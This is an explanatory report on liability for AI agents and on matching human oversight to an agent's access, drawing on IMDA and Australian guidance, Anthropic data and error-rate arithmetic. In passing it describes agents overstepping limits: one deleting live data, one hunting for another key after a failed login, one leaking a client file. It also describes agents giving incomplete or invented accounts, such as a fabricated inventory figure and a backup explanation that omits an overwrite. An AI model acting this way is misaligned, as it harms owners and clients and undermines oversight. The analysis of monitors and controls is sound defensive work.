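Insurance may cover some of the firm's loss. Reed Smith advises businesses to check their product liability, cyber and professional insurance for exclusions, and to make sure their contracts assign responsibility for security updates. The accounting firm's agent sent the file through a valid login, so the firm would need to check whether its cyber policy covers losses that don't involve a break-in. It would also need to check whether its professional policy covers mistakes by software as well as by staff.

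AI regulation usually adds few duties for a firm that deploys a general-purpose agent. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and whether such an agent counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended use. An agent that tidies a mailbox normally wouldn't, but one that a company uses to rank job applicants could. US state laws on frontier AI apply to large developers of the most capable models and don't cover most people who deploy agents.

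### Whether the deployer or the developer should pay

People who would hold the deployer responsible argue that the accounting firm chose to connect an agent to client mail and benefits from the time the agent saves. The firm also knows things the developer doesn't, such as which file belongs to which client. Tests by Yang and colleagues support this point, because even strong automated reviewers couldn't enforce limits that nobody had told them about. If the firm could pass every loss to the developer, it would have less reason to restrict the agent's access.

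The case for holding developers responsible is that one change to a product protects everyone who uses it. Developers choose the defaults and can learn from failures across thousands of customers, while a small firm using the agent may not learn of its first failure until a client complains. Customers also have little information for choosing a safer product. In March 2025, Kolt reported that fewer than 20 percent of developers in the agent index had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 percent had reported an external safety evaluation.

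A formula that the US judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 helps to compare these arguments. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose each firm using the agent has a 0.1 percent chance per year of a leak that costs $100,000, which is an expected loss of $100 a year. If checking every outgoing attachment would cost a firm $60 a year in staff time, the firm is careless not to do it. If the harness maker could add a check for unfamiliar recipients for $200,000 a year and has 20,000 such customers, that check costs $10 a year per firm. Assuming either precaution would prevent the leak, the harness maker can prevent it more cheaply.

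But that check wouldn't have stopped the accountant's agent, which sent the file to another client whose address was already familiar. A better precaution would be to turn off sending for tasks that don't need it. The firm could do this in a minute if the harness had such a setting, and the harness maker could make it the default. The easiest way to prevent the leak therefore depends on both companies, so it's hard to justify a rule that always blames the same one.

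Another objection to developer liability is that it could make agents less useful. A developer that had to pay for every misdirected email might block all attachments, including those that customers want to send. It might also charge careful customers more to cover the losses of careless ones. In 2025, California's legislature considered SB 813, which would have presumed that developers weren't liable for harm from AI that a private organisation had certified.

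It seems reasonable for the client to claim first against the firm, which promised to protect the file and decided what the agent could reach. The firm should then be able to recover part of the cost from a developer whose defaults or defects contributed to the loss. AB 316 leaves room for dividing fault this way. This arrangement won't work well if the firm can't afford to pay the client, or if the developer's terms prevent the firm from recovering anything, which also gives the developer less financial reason to fix the fault. When nobody can identify the deployer, as happened at first with MJ Rathbun, the injured person may have no one to claim against except the companies that supplied or hosted the agent.

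## Matching oversight to the breadth of access

An agent's owner has to decide how closely to supervise it before it causes any harm. Oversight is proportionate if the harm it prevents justifies the time it takes and the work it blocks. Having a person approve every page an agent reads would take too much time, while checking the logs once a month would be too little for an agent that can delete a customer database. Most agents need a level of supervision between these two, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much.

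### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its capabilities. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without involving its user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each step. Autonomy also differs from access, since a program that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised.

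They describe five levels and name each after the user's role. The table applies them to the earlier example of an agent that fixes the dates on a company's invoices and announces the fix.

| User's role | How the work is divided | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads the work, and the agent helps on request | The owner finds the faulty code and asks for a suggested correction |
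| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The owner writes the announcement while the agent edits the code |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice | The agent asks which time zone the customers use, then continues |
| Approver | The agent works alone except at critical steps | The owner approves the merge and the announcement |
| Observer | The agent needs no approval, and the user watches or checks later | The owner reads the log the next morning |

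An owner may want to play several of these roles within one task, perhaps observer while the agent runs tests and approver when it writes to customers. A single level for the whole agent doesn't allow for that. The same problem affects the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose, in which an outside body would certify how an agent behaves. If an owner connects a mailbox after certification, the agent can do more damage at the same level of autonomy.

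### Whether a person should approve every action

Anthropic opposes any legal requirement that people approve every action an agent takes. It proposes requiring instead that people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. It also relies partly on agents to stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. But only about 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, compared with 35 percent to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

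Margaret Mitchell and colleagues took a much stricter position in 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, they argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

In Anthropic's data, risk and autonomy don't always go together. Anthropic had Claude score groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for each. Routine checks of whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because the scores compare different tasks. An agent that retrieves medical records could still become more dangerous if nobody supervised it.

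The disagreement depends largely on whether a person could intervene in time. Monitoring works reasonably well for an agent that spends an hour editing code on its own branch, but not for a deletion that takes seconds, as at PocketOS. The case for requiring a person to approve an action beforehand is much stronger when the action is quick and irreversible.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft, addresses what the company's own models should do when a task conflicts with their limits. It is meant to guide the models' development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task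 rather than work around the rules.

An agent that behaved this way would have stopped when its login failed instead of searching for another key. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, and even successful training only makes a behaviour more likely. The model would also need some indication that a rule existed, which was often missing in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

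### What governments recommend

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the revised version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations first assess how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The possible harm depends on factors such as access to sensitive data and whether the agent's changes can be reversed. The likelihood depends on factors such as the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems.

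Organisations then set checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's action. IMDA suggests them for high-stakes decisions, for irreversible actions such as payments and sent messages, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own, for example for purchases above a certain amount. If the agent can't reach the approver, the system should refuse the action by default.

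IMDA also recommends measuring how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond, to detect careless approval. But a low rejection rate may only mean that most proposals are harmless. An organisation would learn more by occasionally inserting a test request that people should refuse but that does no harm if approved, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter about which tasks agents should do at all. The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If an agent asks to delete logs, a person should review the request before the logs are deleted.

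| | Singapore's framework | The agencies' joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Those whose remaining risk the organisation can accept | Only low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive |
| Access | The minimum each task needs | The minimum each task needs, and never broad or unrestricted |
| When a person approves | At high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Before high-impact actions, such as system resets or deleting critical records |
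| Legal force | Voluntary | Recommendations |

Under the agencies' standard, an agent with unrestricted shell, email, git and browser access is unacceptable, however well its owner supervises it. For OpenClaw, IMDA similarly advises against a single "all-powerful" agent and recommends several agents with narrow roles, kept off any main work or personal device that holds sensitive data.

Neither document creates penalties. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do whether or not they follow the framework. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has separate criteria for government bodies, including a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised individuals to use agents only for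 low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

### Four tests for an action

The breadth of an agent's access determines the worst it could do, but is a poor guide to what it will do next. An agent with all four tools may spend an hour reading code and then email every customer. If the owner must approve every action, hundreds of prompts about harmless file reads will pile up, but supervision loose enough for the reading would let the email go out unchecked.

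Four questions can separate most of these actions:

1. Can someone undo it? Editing a file with a saved copy passes. Sending a message does not.
2. Does it affect anyone besides the owner? A wrong calculation in a private draft harms nobody else, but a wrong invoice misleads a customer.
3. Did the owner clearly authorize it? "Fix the invoice dates" covers editing the code that prints them. It doesn't clearly cover correcting old invoices in the live database.
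4. Would someone notice a mistake in time? A failed test appears within seconds, while a wrong tax rate may go unnoticed until the end of the year.

The answers shouldn't be averaged into one score, because a single bad answer may mean a person has to decide. For example, an unauthorized action needs the owner's agreement even if it is harmless and easy to reverse.

Each answer still depends partly on what else the agent can access. Opening an unfamiliar web page, for example, is riskier when the agent can also read private mail and send messages.

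Dayos, a business software company, used similar questions when it assigned its internal IT requests to an agent. According to IMDA, it scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether the action was reversible and whether human review was realistic. The agent could handle about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it could diagnose the problem but needed an engineer's approval to fix it. Dayos barred the agent from handling the remaining 10 percent, which included security changes and updates to live systems.

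Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible and audits a sample of the automated work every two weeks. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password again, but it can't undo what the impostor read in the meantime, and an audit two weeks later would be far too late. The agent asks the requester to confirm the action, but here the requester is the impostor. If Dayos had asked who else a mistake would affect and how soon anyone would notice, it would probably have put password resets in a stricter group.

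### How small error rates add up

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be likely to make one during a long job. If each action has the same chance *p* of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that averages one error per 1,000 actions has about a 39 percent chance of making at least one error in 500 actions, and about a 63 percent chance in 1,000. To keep the chance below 1 percent over 500 actions, it would have to average no more than about one error per 50,000 actions.

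Real failures often cluster, as the repeated runs in AuthorizationBench suggest. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer jobs contain a failure but those jobs contain more of them. The formula is therefore only a rough guide.

The chance of a failure also says nothing about its cost. If *L* is the average loss from one failure, the expected loss from a job is:

*n* × *p* × *L*

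If an agent makes one mistake per 1,000 actions and the average mistake costs $2,000, a job of 500 actions has an expected loss of $1,000. If tighter access and tested backups reduce the average cost of a mistake to $50, the expected loss falls to $25. Improving the agent alone would achieve the same result only if it made one mistake per 40,000 actions. An owner can usually set up a backup more easily than make the model 40 times more reliable.

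An action can also have a low average loss but ruin the owner if it goes wrong once. A small company may accept a hundred mistakes that cost $50 each but not a 1 percent chance of losing all its customer records, even if the expected losses are equal. Actions that could cause such a loss need a firm restriction, even if failures are rare.

### An illustrative job of 1,000 actions

If a small company's owner approves only an agent's irreversible actions, there is time to check each one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that 0.8 percent of the 998,481 tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent with all four tools that took 1,000 actions would need about 8 approvals. At two minutes each, enough to read a draft email and check the address, these would take 16 minutes. Approving all 1,000 actions at 20 seconds each would take more than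 five and a half hours.

This helps, but it doesn't make the approvals reliable. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only about 17 percent of clearly dangerous commands, even early in a session. If one of the eight actions were dangerous, an owner who did no better would approve it about five times in six.

Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people in Yan's experiment more careful, but they refused about 54 percent of the overreach, perhaps because the prompts used plain language. The next table uses both refusal rates and the 83 percent of overreaching actions that Claude Code's reviewer blocked in Anthropic's March test. It assumes that people and the reviewer make mistakes independently.

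| Control | Dangerous actions that go ahead, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A person who refuses 17% | 83 |
| A person who refuses 54% | 46 |
| An automated reviewer that blocks 83% | 17 |
| The reviewer, then the person who refuses 17% | 14 |
| The reviewer, then the person who refuses 54% | 8 |
| The agent has no access that permits the action | 0 |

The combined results are probably too optimistic, because people in Anthropic's experiment tended to miss the same commands the reviewer missed. The last row is reliable only if the restriction has no gaps, such as a forgotten key in another file.

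A plain-language explanation of a command can leave out a risk. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands to the user. In one example, the agent proposes to back up a database and explains that this is a "read-only operation" that won't change the database. That is true, but the explanation doesn't mention that the command saves the backup under today's date, so it would overwrite one made earlier the same day. An approval prompt should state what an action could replace or delete, preferably after a check by something other than the agent that proposed it.

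The owner also has to consider the 992 actions that nobody approved. With one error per 1,000 actions, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them goes wrong. Someone can undo such a mistake only after noticing it, and by then it may have affected other people.

Something must also identify the eight irreversible actions. Suppose an automated classifier recognises 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other actions. The owner would get about 27 approval requests, only 7 of them for irreversible actions, and about one irreversible action would run without approval.

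The 0.8 percent figure may not apply to this company either. Claude judged each tool call separately, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes reversible. An agent that answers customers' email could take 100 irreversible actions in every 1,000. Its owner would need tighter limits on what the agent can send, as well as more approvals.

### Controls for each class of action

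The four tests suggest different combinations of restriction, automated review, approval and later audit.

| Class of action | Restriction | Automated review | Approval | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private and easy to undo, such as editing code on the agent's own branch | A sandbox with one project folder | Only for attempts to leave the sandbox | None | A regular sample |
| Easy to undo but used by others, such as merging code | A protected main branch and staged release | Every action | A person other than the one who requested the work | Results checked soon after release |
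| Hard to undo and outside the company, such as email or a payment | Approved recipients and spending limits | Every action, before the person sees it | Each action, or a small batch of similar ones | The sent folder or account checked the same day |
| Potentially disastrous, such as deleting live data or backups, or changing the agent's own permissions | No credentials for the action | The agent's written plan | A person carries out the action with a separate login | Every case |

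If an action fits the first three classes but the owner didn't clearly authorize it, the agent should ask before continuing. An automated reviewer's approval can't replace the owner's permission, so if the owner is asleep, the harness should hold the action until morning, even though this makes the agent slower.

An agent with narrower access needs fewer controls. An agent that works on a copy of one project without network access can take only actions in the first class. Anthropic provides such an isolated environment so that Claude Code can run unattended, without a permission prompt for each action. An agent with all four tools and the owner's own logins can take actions in every class. Its owner should remove the credentials for the most dangerous classes before deciding how to supervise the rest.

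Owners can also widen access gradually, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. An email agent might begin by saving drafts, then send routine replies to known customers after its owner has checked a few hundred drafts. But a few hundred good drafts are weak evidence about rare errors. If 300 independent drafts contain no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so wider access should come with limits on the damage one mistake could do.

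### Objections to judging each action

The tests require judgement that the agent may not have. The PocketOS agent, if its explanation was accurate, would probably have classified its deletion as minor. The owner can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by setting rules in advance, such as requiring approval for any request to delete storage. But fixed rules are crude for a browser because they can't easily separate harmless clicks from payments. Even Waghmare and Sufi had trouble rating whether actions are reversible.

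The owner could treat every doubtful action as irreversible. This is sensible for an agent that rarely encounters such actions, but one that encounters them often would again produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. In that case, it is often better to remove the doubt, for example by replacing general browser access with a tool that can read a bank balance but can't make a transfer.

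Another objection is that individually harmless steps can add up to harm. If payments below $50 need no approval, an agent can make 40 payments of $45 and spend $1,800 without asking anyone. Mistakes can also grow as they pass from one step to the next. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock in later steps. Each order may look reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know the figure is wrong.

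Limits on totals help with the first problem. A daily cap of $200 would block the fifth payment, whatever the reason for it. For the second problem, someone must check the figure against the actual stock before the agent relies on it. A reviewer that sees the whole session can catch some harmful combinations of actions, but not those spread across several weeks or agents. Later audits should therefore cover totals and outcomes as well as individual actions.

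Strict limits may also lead users to switch them off. This is a real problem, since many Claude Code sessions run without permission checks. As a hypothetical example, suppose strict controls prevent 90 percent of harm when left on, but half of users find them annoying and disable them. Milder controls prevent 70 percent, and only a tenth of users disable them. If all users face the same risk, the strict controls prevent 45 percent of the total harm and the milder ones prevent 63 percent.

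This is a better argument against constant prompts than against restrictions in general. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is a restriction that made prompts much rarer. But some restrictions do block useful work, and an employer can't solve that just by locking the settings. Staff may respond by running an unapproved agent on a personal laptop, where the company can't limit what the agent does and has no logs of it.
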